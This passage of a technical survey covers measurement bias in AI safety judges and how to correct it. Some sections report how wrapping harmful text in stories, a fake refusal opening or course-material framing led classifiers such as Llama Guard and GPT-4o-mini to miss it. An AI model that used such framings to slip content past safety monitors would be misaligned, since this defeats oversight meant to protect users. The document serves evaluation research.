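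Three judges became more lenient by similar amounts, with criterion shifts of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.63. Much of the apparent difference in their sensitivity to stories therefore comes from their different starting criteria. Llama Guard 3 became stricter, with a shift of 0.28. The gap between its shift and the average of the other three is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.33, which is better evidence of a judge-by-format interaction than the false negatives provide. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the figures suggest, because Llama Guard 3 was singled out after the results were known.

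These figures conflict with the Rasch model's assumption that all judges discriminate equally well. Under that assumption, the difference in log-odds between harmful and safe responses should be roughly the same for every judge. Even for the original responses, before any change of format, the difference is 2.2 logits for ShieldGemma, 3.3 for the HarmBench classifier, 5.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 5.9 for WildGuard.

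A judge-by-format term doesn't fix the problem, because it shifts the judge's threshold equally for harmful and safe content. Stories lowered the HarmBench classifier's log-odds of flagging by 1.42 for harmful responses and by 0.55 for safe ones. A single shift of −1.15 would reproduce the classifier's total of 39 flags, but it predicts 15 misses and 4 false alarms, when the classifier made 18 and 7. The model would estimate the overall leniency about right, but the difference between harmful and safe responses would appear as misfit.

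Mignemi and colleagues note that extended Rasch models let a rater's severity shift but still assume that all raters are equally consistent. Letting the slope vary by judge and format would relax this assumption but give up invariance. Many generalized models also assume that the quality being rated follows a bell curve. A test set of half plainly harmful and half plainly safe responses has two peaks, so the bell-curve assumption would need checking.

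### Regression models with format terms

Regression can estimate both kinds of format effect at once. In a probit model, which works with the z function from signal detection theory, the terms have a direct interpretation:

z[P(flag)] = −(c_j + φ_f + κ_jf) + (d_j + δ_f + ω_jf) × h

Here h is ½ for harmful content and −½ for safe content, c_j is judge j's criterion, and d_j is its discriminability. The terms φ_f and κ_jf are the shared and judge-specific changes in leniency caused by format f, and δ_f and ω_jf are the corresponding changes in discriminability. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information* uses the same equivalence to study when people expect antibiotics, but codes h slightly differently. Grading prompts would enter the equation the same way formats do.

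*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework for regressions of this sort. It models a score as the sum of effects for the grader, the item and the model that wrote the answer, plus interactions between them. For scores with several levels, it uses ordered logistic regression, which also estimates the cutoffs between levels. The framework is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for every effect.

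The model's length term is the closest to a format term. Each grader has its own slope for how much extra length changes its log-odds of preferring an answer, and the slopes come from a shared distribution. The mean of that distribution is the general length bias, and its spread shows how much graders differ. Replacing length with a marker for "story" would give a general story effect and a separate estimate for each judge. Because the judges share a distribution, the model pulls poorly measured estimates toward the average. WildGuard's shift of −1.90 logits, which depends on a single missed original, would probably shrink a good deal.

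The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, meaning the graders agree less than expected by chance. When Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average strictness from the fitted model, simulate new scores and recalculate alpha, it rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. Removing the format terms in the same way would show how much agreement improves without them.

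All of their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased real judges are. Regression also can't repair a confounded dataset. In the length example, the model doesn't include a measure of answer quality, so a positive slope could mean that longer answers are better. The fictional researcher in the example grades the same pairs as the automated grader, and the difference between their slopes is safer evidence of bias than the automated grader's slope alone.

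### Studies that come close

No published study appears to cross content, format, judge and grading prompt in one design. Several cross some of these factors, including *Context Over Content* (2026), in which three judges graded 1,520 fixed responses under four system prompts that described different consequences of the verdict. This produced 18,240 verdicts, but each response appeared in only one format.

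| Study | Judges | Grading prompts per judge | Versions of each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhang, main experiment | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| *Context Over Content* | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Eiras and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 | 2 for one judge, 1 for the rest | Up to 7 |

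Zhou and colleagues come closest to separating response format from judge and prompt, and their results suggest that the effect of format depends heavily on both. Adding a short refusal and a "hypothetically" before the unchanged harmful text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under a general grading prompt, but 1.7% under a prompt to grade only the content. Under the general prompt, the same addition flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. A different addition, which presented the text as university course material, flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts and 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. A study with one judge and one grading prompt could therefore have found a large format effect or none. However, these additions make claims as well as changing the style, so they don't test format alone.

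The effect also varied with the model that wrote the reply. The refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, 26% on replies from Llama 2 and 8% on replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the bias is this uneven, it would not cancel out in comparisons between target models, even if they all used the same opening.

Format can also make a judge noisier. When GPT-4o-mini graded each reply three times, it gave mixed verdicts on 0.5% of the original replies and on 10% after the refusal was added. An analysis that assumes equal noise in every format would be wrong here, and a study that grades each reply only once couldn't detect the difference.

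### A study that would settle the matter

A fully crossed design is affordable. With 100 contents, 4 formats, 5 judges, 4 grading prompts and 2 repeats, it needs 16,000 verdicts. Zhou and colleagues collected more verdicts than that from small and mid-sized models for under $10. Frontier judges would cost more, but people's time would probably be the largest expense.

Many of the contents should be borderline cases, and all should be complete responses. About 60% of the replies that Zhou and colleagues used stop mid-sentence, and a model asked to rewrite such a reply might finish it.

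The four formats could be plain prose, a numbered list, a story and JSON, which is still untested. One model should write all four versions, including the plain prose. Eiras and colleagues compared rewritten stories with untouched originals, so their story effect includes any effect of rewriting itself. That effect was probably small, because misses hardly changed when the same model rewrote the responses as bullet lists.

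At least three people should then rate the harmfulness of each of the 400 versions on a graded scale, with no rater seeing two versions of the same content. A second group could compare versions side by side.

The grading prompts need a similar check. Weng and colleagues listed six aspects of meaning and accepted a rewritten policy only if three annotators agreed that it preserved all six. Ninety-seven percent of the rewrites intended to be equivalent passed the first time, and a model rewrote the rest until they passed.

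All five judges must accept written instructions, which rules out some of the classifiers with the best-documented format effects. Zhou and colleagues, for example, ran Llama Guard 4 in its native format with no grading prompt. Such classifiers could form a separate arm without the prompt facet, with 800 verdicts each.

Researchers should fit both a generalizability model and a Rasch-type model. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* applied both to human raters scoring a test for managers, where five raters' severities spanned 0.68 logits. The generalizability analysis would estimate 15 components plus the variation between repeats, including the format-by-judge and format-by-prompt components that no current study can isolate. The Rasch-type model would show the direction of each shift, and a version with free slopes would show whether format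 affects discrimination.

Five judges are enough to compare those five but too few to describe judges in general. If judges are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from five of them runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. Judges and formats are therefore best treated as fixed effects. Dropping the second repeat would allow eight grading prompts instead of four with the same number of gradings, but the extra noise Zhou and colleagues found in altered replies is a reason to keep the repeat.

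The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Stories raise the bar for all five judges under all four prompts, and human ratings don't change | A general format bias |
| The shifts differ in sign, and the format-by-judge component is larger than the format component | Separate biases in particular judges |
| The shift appears under some grading prompts and disappears under others | A bias that depends on the instructions |
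| Judges and people both rate the stories as less harmful, by similar amounts | A real difference in harm |
| The average shift is close to zero and the judges' own shifts vary little | Evidence against a general format bias |

The last result depends on what counts as "close to zero". Dubois and colleagues mention a commonly used range of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which is at most about 4.5 percentage points. For a 95% interval to fit inside that range, the standard error has to be below about 0.09 logits. If one judge graded 100 borderline contents in two formats under one prompt, the standard error would be up to 0.28. The proposed study could perhaps rule out a meaningful bias for the panel as a whole, but doing so for a single judge would take several hundred more contents.

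## Correcting grades with human-labelled samples

An evaluator can sometimes correct a biased judge's grades instead of replacing the judge. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also graded, and the evaluator uses the differences to adjust the judge's other grades. Correction methods make different assumptions about these differences, and most become inaccurate when response format changes how the judge grades.

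In the rewriting experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of harmful responses and flagged 22% of safe ones in their original form. For responses rewritten as stories, it missed 36% of harmful ones and flagged 14% of safe ones. Suppose those rates hold in a benchmark where 30% of responses are harmful. The classifier would report a harmful rate of 41.8% for responses in their original form (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.22) and 29.0% for stories (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.14). The story figure is close to the true 30% only because misses and false alarms almost cancel at this harm rate. If 60% of the stories were harmful, the classifier would report 44%.

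### Constant and linear corrections

The simplest method subtracts a constant. If the judge reports 41.8% where people find 30%, the evaluator takes 11.8 points off every rate. This assumes that the judge is too strict by the same amount everywhere. For a yes-or-no judge, that is false even within one format, because the gap depends on the true share of harmful responses, p:

gap = FPR − p × (FNR + FPR)

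For the HarmBench classifier on original responses, the gap is 5 points when half the responses are harmful and 20 points when 5% are. A Rasch severity estimate applies the constant to the log-odds instead. This suits yes-or-no verdicts better, but it still shifts every format equally unless the model includes a judge-by-format term.

Judges that use a longer scale can have the right average and still produce the wrong rate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant an answer was acceptable without edits. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was within 0.12 points of the workers' average, but it rated 78.4% of answers acceptable, while the workers rated 61.1% acceptable. Its scores were bunched near the cutoff, so subtracting 0.12 from each would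 not fix the rate.

A linear map adds a slope, which can stretch out scores that a judge has squeezed together:

corrected score = α + β × judge's score

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits this map with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model gives a range of plausible values for α and β. It can also use information from other rubrics when a rubric has few labels, although the experiment used only one rubric.

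Morandi simulated the judge in that experiment by treating GPT-4's quality scores for 1,700 answers as the truth and distorting them with a formula that made them about 0.7 points too low on a 1-to-5 scale. With 100 labelled answers, the linear map cut the error in the average score from 0.71 to 0.04 points, and the average error for a single answer from 0.74 to 0.36. With 1,500 labels, the error for a single answer was still 0.36, because a straight line cannot fit the curved part of the distortion. A more flexible neural-network correction reduced that error to 0.34 with 100 labels and 0.32 with 1,500. Morandi ran it on only one random split of the data, so the small advantage at 100 labels may be due to chance.

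The slope β also works as a warning sign. Morandi recommends an alert when the probability that β is below 0.3 exceeds 5%. When β is that low, the judge's scores barely rise with the true scores, so they carry little information for any correction to recover.

### Order-preserving calibration

Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher judge score never means a lower human score, so the fit need not be a straight line. The evaluator averages the human labels at each judge score. Wherever that average falls as the judge's score rises, the evaluator merges the neighbouring scores and gives them a common value, which produces a step function that never decreases.

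Lyu and Thompson fitted such staircases to part of their data and tested them on other tasks. For the 32 configurations with nearly complete data, average bias fell to 0.003 points or less on the nine-point scale. But the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Each answer had only one rating, so disagreement between workers must account for some of the unexplained variance, and the 8.5% understates how well the judges track quality. Even so, the results show that removing a judge's average bias is much easier than making its individual grades informative.

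Calibrated scores can also give a wrong rate if the evaluator applies a cutoff to them. If 40% of the responses with a certain score are harmful, each gets a calibrated value of 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 counts none of them as harmful. Averaging the values gives the correct 40%. In the same study, applying a cutoff left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable answers. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the probability of acceptance directly, the error fell to 0.1 points or less. A constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so a correct overall rate doesn't show that the judge's scores were useful. All these results concern the quality of workplace answers, and harmfulness judges may match human labels more or less closely.

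### Rasch-adjusted scores

A many-facet Rasch model can adjust for differences between raters without treating any of them as correct, provided that their assignments overlap. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies one to human labels, which evaluators use to calibrate automated judges. Fifteen people had rated news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on seven-point scales. A model called T5 had the best raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback, one of which had been graded by harsh raters, moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

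Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their study a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately to each source because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a facet. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point. They also had no independent measure of quality to confirm that the new ranking is better.

If the same judges grade every response, adjusting for their strictness cannot change the order of the responses. A Rasch model then ranks the responses by total score, and differences in strictness cancel out. The adjustment helps when different raters grade different responses. This is common with human raters, but a program can usually send every response to every judge.

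### Why format has to enter the correction

A correction that uses only the judge's score gives a list and a story with the same score the same corrected value. If people find the stories with that score harmful more often than the lists, that value is wrong for at least one format. This is true of linear, isotonic and neural-network corrections, however many labels the evaluator collects.

In the running example, the HarmBench classifier flags some of the original responses and passes the rest. Of these, 63% of the flagged responses and 6% of the passed ones are harmful. For stories, the figures are 66% and 15%. A map fitted to equal numbers of both formats gives every flagged response a value of 0.64 and every passed response a value of 0.11. The estimated harmful rate is 33.4% for the originals and 26.6% for the stories. These average to the true rate of 30%, but they still differ by 6.8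 points even though the two sets are equally harmful.

Morandi's artificial judge has a similar bias built in. It adds 0.35 points to some mid-range answers for being wordy, but neither correction takes wordiness as an input. A linear map with the fitted slope of 0.86 leaves about 0.30 of the 0.35 points.

The remedy is to calibrate within groups of responses. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for judges that choose between two answers. It defines bias as the gap between the judge's average confidence in an answer and the share of people who prefer that answer, within a given group and confidence band. A program uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two texts to search for groups with such gaps, then corrects those gaps.

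The study looked for bias by position, length and model family in five datasets, one of which lacked model names. Calibrating each group separately gave a lower error than using a single map in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Giving the program each pair's group reduced the length-related error by another 32% on average. An evaluator who suspects a format bias should therefore label the formats rather than rely on software to find them.

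Group-wise calibration needs a lot of data. Specifying the groups cut the length-related error from 5.6% to about 2.8% with 73,900 pairs, but the position-related error was still 12.5% with 709 pairs. The larger dataset contains safety-oriented requests, but the study counted the more helpful answer as correct. For a dangerous request, that answer may be the more harmful one, so these results do not show how well the method corrects harmfulness grades.

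### Correcting a rate for known errors

Score maps also depend on how common harm was in the labelled sample. Suppose an evaluator fits a map to the original responses, of which 30% are harmful, and applies it to similar responses of which only 5% are. The HarmBench classifier flags 25.3% of the new set, and the map converts this to an estimated harmful rate of 20.6%.

Error-rate correction avoids this problem by treating harmful and safe responses separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. In these terms, the formula for the attack success rate, here called the observed rate, becomes

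observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. For the set with 5% harmful responses, it gives (0.253 + 0.78 − 1)/0.66 = 0.05, the correct rate.

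The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe responses equally often. When a judge does little better than chance, J is close to 0, so a small error in the observed rate produces a large error in the estimate.

### What happens with borrowed error rates

The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and in the new responses. Suppose an evaluator labels original responses, measures a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.78, and uses them to correct the grades of a target model that answers in stories:

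(0.290 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.070 / 0.66 = 10.6%

The true rate is 30%, and the uncorrected figure was 29.0%. The other corrections also fail when the evaluator learns them from original responses and applies them to stories:

| Correction | Estimated harmful rate for the stories |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Constant offset from original responses | 17.2% |
| Score map from original responses | 22.7% |
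| Error rates from original responses | 10.6% |
| Error rates from stories | 30.0% |

The uncorrected figure is accurate because the chosen harm rate is 30%, but the correction fails at other rates too. The corrected rate for stories is zero or negative whenever the true rate is 16% or lower. Even if the evaluator sets negative estimates to zero, correcting with the borrowed error rates makes the story estimate worse whenever the true rate is above about 9%.

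The correction also widens false gaps between target models. If two models have the same true rate of 30% but one answers plainly and the other writes stories, their raw rates differ by 12.8 points. Correcting with the original error rates increases the difference to 19.4 points, because the formula divides every difference by 0.66.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed this amplification in real data on correctness. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (J of 0.38 and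 0.53).

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each target model and the difference between them, with intervals. A small difference in J doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, about twice the raw gap in one case and one and a half times in the other.

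The same thing can happen with harmfulness grades. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed a much larger share of Llama 3's harmful responses than of Llama 2's (p = 0.009, Fisher's exact test). Whether the cause is topic or style, one set of error rates does not fit both models. Correcting Llama 3's reported rate of 1.9% with the classifier's error rates on Llama 2 lowers it to 0.9%, even further from the human-labelled rate of 5.0%.

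### Using labels from the same target model

Evaluators can avoid borrowed error rates by labelling a random sample of the target model's own responses. Fiedler tested a method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human rate in that sample and uses the judge only to refine it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in sample)

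The weight λ shrinks toward zero when the judge is uninformative, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate. The method also corrects for format bias in the overall rate, since a random sample contains each format in roughly the right proportion, but it does not correct individual grades. In Fiedler's mathematics data, it put the two models within one point of each other. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

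Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the rate of harmful responses and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within bounds set by the labelled sample. The bounds are wide when there are few labels and tighten as more are added. They prevent a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible error rates.

They tested the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels, by estimating how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Fitting separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident judgments reduced it by over 30% when labels were scarce, though a 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. On a dataset of toxic comments,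 where they estimated a classifier's error rate, the corresponding reductions in mean squared error were up to 9% and 23%.

The bounds can also create a bias that more data will not remove, if they exclude the judge's true error rates. Shen and colleagues analysed fixed error rates and found that the false positive rate matters most when harm is rare. At a 5% harm rate, a mistake in the assumed false positive rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. An evaluator who takes the false positive rate from a different format could therefore get a badly biased result even if the sensitivity is right.

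### How many labels a correction needs

Published error rates are themselves estimates, and a correction passes their uncertainty on to the result. For error-rate correction, the variance is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

Here r is the observed rate and n is the number of graded responses. Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled harmful and safe responses. With 50 labelled stories of each kind, the corrected 30% for the HarmBench classifier has a margin of error of about 16 points, even if the classifier grades an unlimited number of stories. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 1,000 labelled stories.

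Labelling about 320 randomly chosen stories and ignoring the judge would give the same precision. Error-rate correction saves labour only if the evaluator can reuse the error rates for many target models, and reused rates are likely to be wrong.

Combining a random labelled sample with the judge's verdicts does save some labels. By a formula from Shen and colleagues, the largest possible saving equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The error rates from the rewriting experiment imply these savings:

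| Judge and format | Labels saved if 30% are harmful | Labels saved if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, original | 66% | 26% |
| WildGuard, story | 66% | 35% |
| HarmBench classifier, original | 38% | 11% |
| HarmBench classifier, story | 25% | 9% |

Savings are smaller when harm is rare because false alarms then make up most of the flags. In the occupational study, where the calibrated judges explained little of the variance, adding their scores to the human ratings did not consistently improve precision.

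The labelled sample must include responses that the judge passed, to avoid the verification bias that affected *A Coin Flip for Safety*. But if 5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 500 will contain only about 25 harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity separately in several formats. The evaluator can instead label a larger share of flagged responses than of passed ones, and give the flagged ones less weight in the analysis.

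Fiedler recommends bootstrap intervals. The evaluator repeatedly resamples both the labelled and the unlabelled responses, recalculates the correction each time and reports the range of results. An interval based only on the graded responses leaves out the uncertainty in the error rates and is too narrow. When two target models answer the same requests, each resample should keep their answers paired. If the labelled responses came from the wrong format, bootstrapping will not reveal the problem, and a narrow interval can still exclude the true rate.

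### Recalibrating when the judge changes

A correction is valid only for the judge the evaluator calibrated. Sunkavalli's essay audit found large changes in severity between versions of the same model, and a provider can update a model without notice. After such an update, a rise in the harmful rate could mean that the target model has become less safe or that the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a set of human-labelled responses that the current judge regularly regrades. Because the anchors and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. Li's test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. It sets the stakes so that the winnings should not grow on average if nothing has changed, and it raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold. The chance of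 ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the evaluator checks.

In tests on answer quality, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, and the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the grading prompt stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

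After an alarm, the evaluator can run the new judge on the existing labelled responses and recalculate the judge's error rates. This needs no new human labels, because the labels describe the responses, not the judge.

Anchors can reveal a change only in the formats they contain. If every anchor is a list, the anchors won't show that a new judge is more lenient toward stories. Li's method is also designed to ignore changes in the target model. If an update makes that model answer in stories more often, a correction based on the old mix of formats becomes wrong, even though the anchors show no change in the judge. To catch both problems, an evaluator needs anchors in every common format and a running count of how often the target model uses each format.

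## Changing the grading prompt or the set of judges

Correcting grades afterwards requires human labels for every judge and format. An evaluator can instead try to keep format from affecting the verdict by rewording the grading prompt, using several judges or rewriting the responses. These methods cost less than human labelling, but researchers have tested few of them on harmfulness verdicts.

### Grading only the harmful content

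Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the same replies under two grading prompts. The general prompt instructs the judge to act as a strict safety evaluator and decide whether the reply gives operationally useful help. Under this prompt, a reply that begins by refusing and then supplies the details is still unsafe. The much shorter content-only prompt instructs the judge to check for "specific, convincing, actionable harmful content" and ignore tone, disclaimers and framing.

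The prompts differed most on the refusal opening, which places a short refusal and a "hypothetically" before the unchanged harmful text. It flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts under the general prompt and 1.7% under the content-only prompt. The general prompt described this case, but the warning did not prevent these errors. Grading each altered reply three times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, as the error rate under the general prompt was still 18.2%.

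The content-only prompt might have reduced misses just by making the judge stricter overall, in which case it should also have flagged more refusals. Zhou and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their flip rates and counts narrow it down:

| Result for GPT-4o-mini | General prompt | Content-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful replies flagged (of 300) | 291 | 286 to 300 |
| Unaltered refusals flagged (of 300) | 34 to 43 | 34 to 39 |
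| Harmful replies newly missed after a refusal opening | 19.9% | 1.7% |
| Harmful replies newly missed after a reflection on ethics | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusals newly flagged after a closing lecture on danger | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The judge flagged about the same number of unaltered replies with either prompt, so the content-only prompt did not work by making the judge stricter overall. It may have made the judge slightly more likely to raise false alarms when a refusal ends with a lecture about weapons and violence, but that result rests on six refusals and is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all the harmful replies were clear-cut, so these counts would barely reflect a change in strictness on borderline replies.

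Only one model graded under both prompts, and the prompts differ in length, role and definition as well as in the instruction to ignore framing. Zhou and colleagues credit the focus on content, but they did not change one feature at a time. Anyone adopting the idea should test the new prompt on the judge they plan to use.

A content-only prompt also narrows the definition of harm. Most harassment contains nothing actionable, and a reply that praises a massacre doesn't either. The MLCommons benchmark counts such endorsement separately for that reason. Focusing on actionable content also doesn't make a prompt robust to rewording. All 12 of Zhang's grading prompts used such a definition, and the harmful rate for copyright requests still varied by 39.6 points across them.

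### Warnings and second passes

An evaluator who knows which bias to expect can warn the judge about it in the grading prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such warnings with a second pass, in which the judge critiques its first verdict for the named bias and then decides again. The paper's formatting test used 500 pairs of maths answers in which the wrong answer had equations and step headings and the right one was plain text.

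Warning the judge about formatting lowered accuracy for all three models, by two to four answers out of 500. The second pass raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 4.4 for Gemma 4 26B. A second pass that didn't name formatting as the problem did not improve Claude's accuracy. Warnings worked much better against made-up citations, where they raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, while the second pass raised it to 65.6%.

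These tests cannot detect overcorrection. The embellished answer was always the wrong one, so a judge that simply penalized formatting or citations would have scored perfectly. In harmfulness grading, warning a judge that stories can disguise harm might make it too strict with stories instead of too lenient, and only a test set that includes safe stories would reveal this.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict also reduces format bias a little. In Soumik's comparison of answer quality, it cut the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik combined the reasoning with a scoring rubric and showed the judge each pair in both orders, Claude's agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown was 0.73, no lower than the original 0.68.

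### Juries

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether a jury of judges, deciding by majority vote, is less sensitive to surface features than a single judge. One jury contained the larger models from each of five families, and another the smaller ones. For the third, called "Strong", they picked three models based on their earlier results. They chose Command R Plus because surface features affected it least, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed well with human labels and had opposite position biases, one favouring the second response it saw and the other the first.

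The Strong jury was the least biased of the three in both the tie test and the win-rate test, but apologies and position still affected it. The jurors' individual results in the table suggest why. Positive numbers show a preference, in percentage points, for the apologetic response or for the first one shown.

| Juror | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Position, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
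| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Average | 37 | 4 | 5 |

The jurors' position biases largely cancel out, but their apology biases do not, because no juror is clearly biased against apologies. Of the 11 models tested, only Command R was. However, choosing jurors to offset one bias can worsen another. For example, replacing Command R Plus with Command R would lower the average apology bias in the tie test from 37 to 21 points, but it would raise the average penalty for a made-up citation from 8 to 24 points, because Command R also has a strong citation bias.

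Position bias was also a poor criterion for choosing jurors, because an evaluator can remove most of it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the jurors and tested the jury on the same data, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new responses.

The juries agreed with human labels 70% or 71% of the time. The best single judge, Llama 3 70B, also reached 71%, so the juries improved on an average judge but not on the best one. The jury of smaller models is the more useful result because it reached 70%, although none of its members exceeded 69%.

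#### What averaging can cancel

Write the bias of judge j toward a format as b + d_j, where b is the bias that judges share and d_j is the judge's own departure from it. The average bias of n judges is

b + (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)/n

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the second part, because positive and negative departures offset each other, but does not change the first part.

When Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, the share flagged fell by 16 points for the HarmBench classifier, 13 for ShieldGemma and 8 for WildGuard, but rose by 4 for Llama Guard 3. Averaging WildGuard with Llama Guard 3 leaves a bias of −2 points. Averaging the three classifiers that became more lenient leaves −12 points, and adding more judges like them would not bring the bias closer to zero.

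Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. If three judges err independently and each misses 30% of harmful stories, the majority misses 22%, but if each misses 70%, as ShieldGemma did, the majority misses 78%. Real judges share many errors, so the benefit in the first case would be smaller. Messing projects that using three judges and three grading prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, but this reflects only the differences among judges and prompts, not a bias they share.

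### Rotating judges across responses

A jury of five requires five times as many calls as one judge if every member grades every response. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the responses among the judges. The evaluator shuffles the requests, then sends the first response to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after the last judge. Each judge grades an equal share, and the total number of calls is the same as for a single judge.

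The method works because the judges' offsets cancel when every judge grades equally often. Zhu and colleagues define a judge's offset as the gap between that judge's average score and the average of the whole panel, so the offsets add up to zero. An incomplete last cycle leaves a small remainder, which is negligible in a large benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has n requests and the evaluator can afford B judge calls for each. Let σ²(r) be the variance between repeated responses to the same request, σ²(j) the variance of the judges' offsets and σ²(e) everything left over. For a panel of K judges, the variance of the average score, apart from the part due to which requests are in the benchmark, is:

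| Allocation | Variance |
|---|---|
| All K judges grade each response | [K σ²(r) + σ²(e)] / (nB) |
| A random judge grades each response | [σ²(r) + σ²(j) + σ²(e)] / (nB) |
| Judges rotate | [σ²(r) + σ²(e)] / (nB) |

Having every judge grade each response removes the offsets, but the budget then covers fewer responses, which is why K appears in the first row. Random assignment covers more responses but can, by chance, give some judges more work than others. Rotation also covers more responses, and it divides the work evenly.

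Zhu and colleagues tested this with five judges on MT-Bench, where judges score answers from 1 to 10. At five calls per question, rotation cut the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment, depending on the target model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the variance components were 0.000 for repeated responses, 0.435 for judges and 0.661 for the rest, so removing the judge component reduces the variance by 0.435/1.096, or 40%.

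Most of the benefit comes from using several judges instead of one. If one randomly chosen judge grades all 80 questions, the full 0.435 remains in the average, however many answers it grades. Assigning a random judge to each question, with one call per question, reduces that to 0.435/80, or about 0.005. Strict rotation adds much less, and it matters most in small benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. With five calls per question, the rate was 51% for a single judge, 33% for random assignment, 27% when all five judges graded each response and 20% for rotation. At 50 calls, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but was still about half for a single judge. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the rate was 20% for a single judge, but all three multi-judge methods matched the panel, so rotation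 had no advantage over random assignment there.

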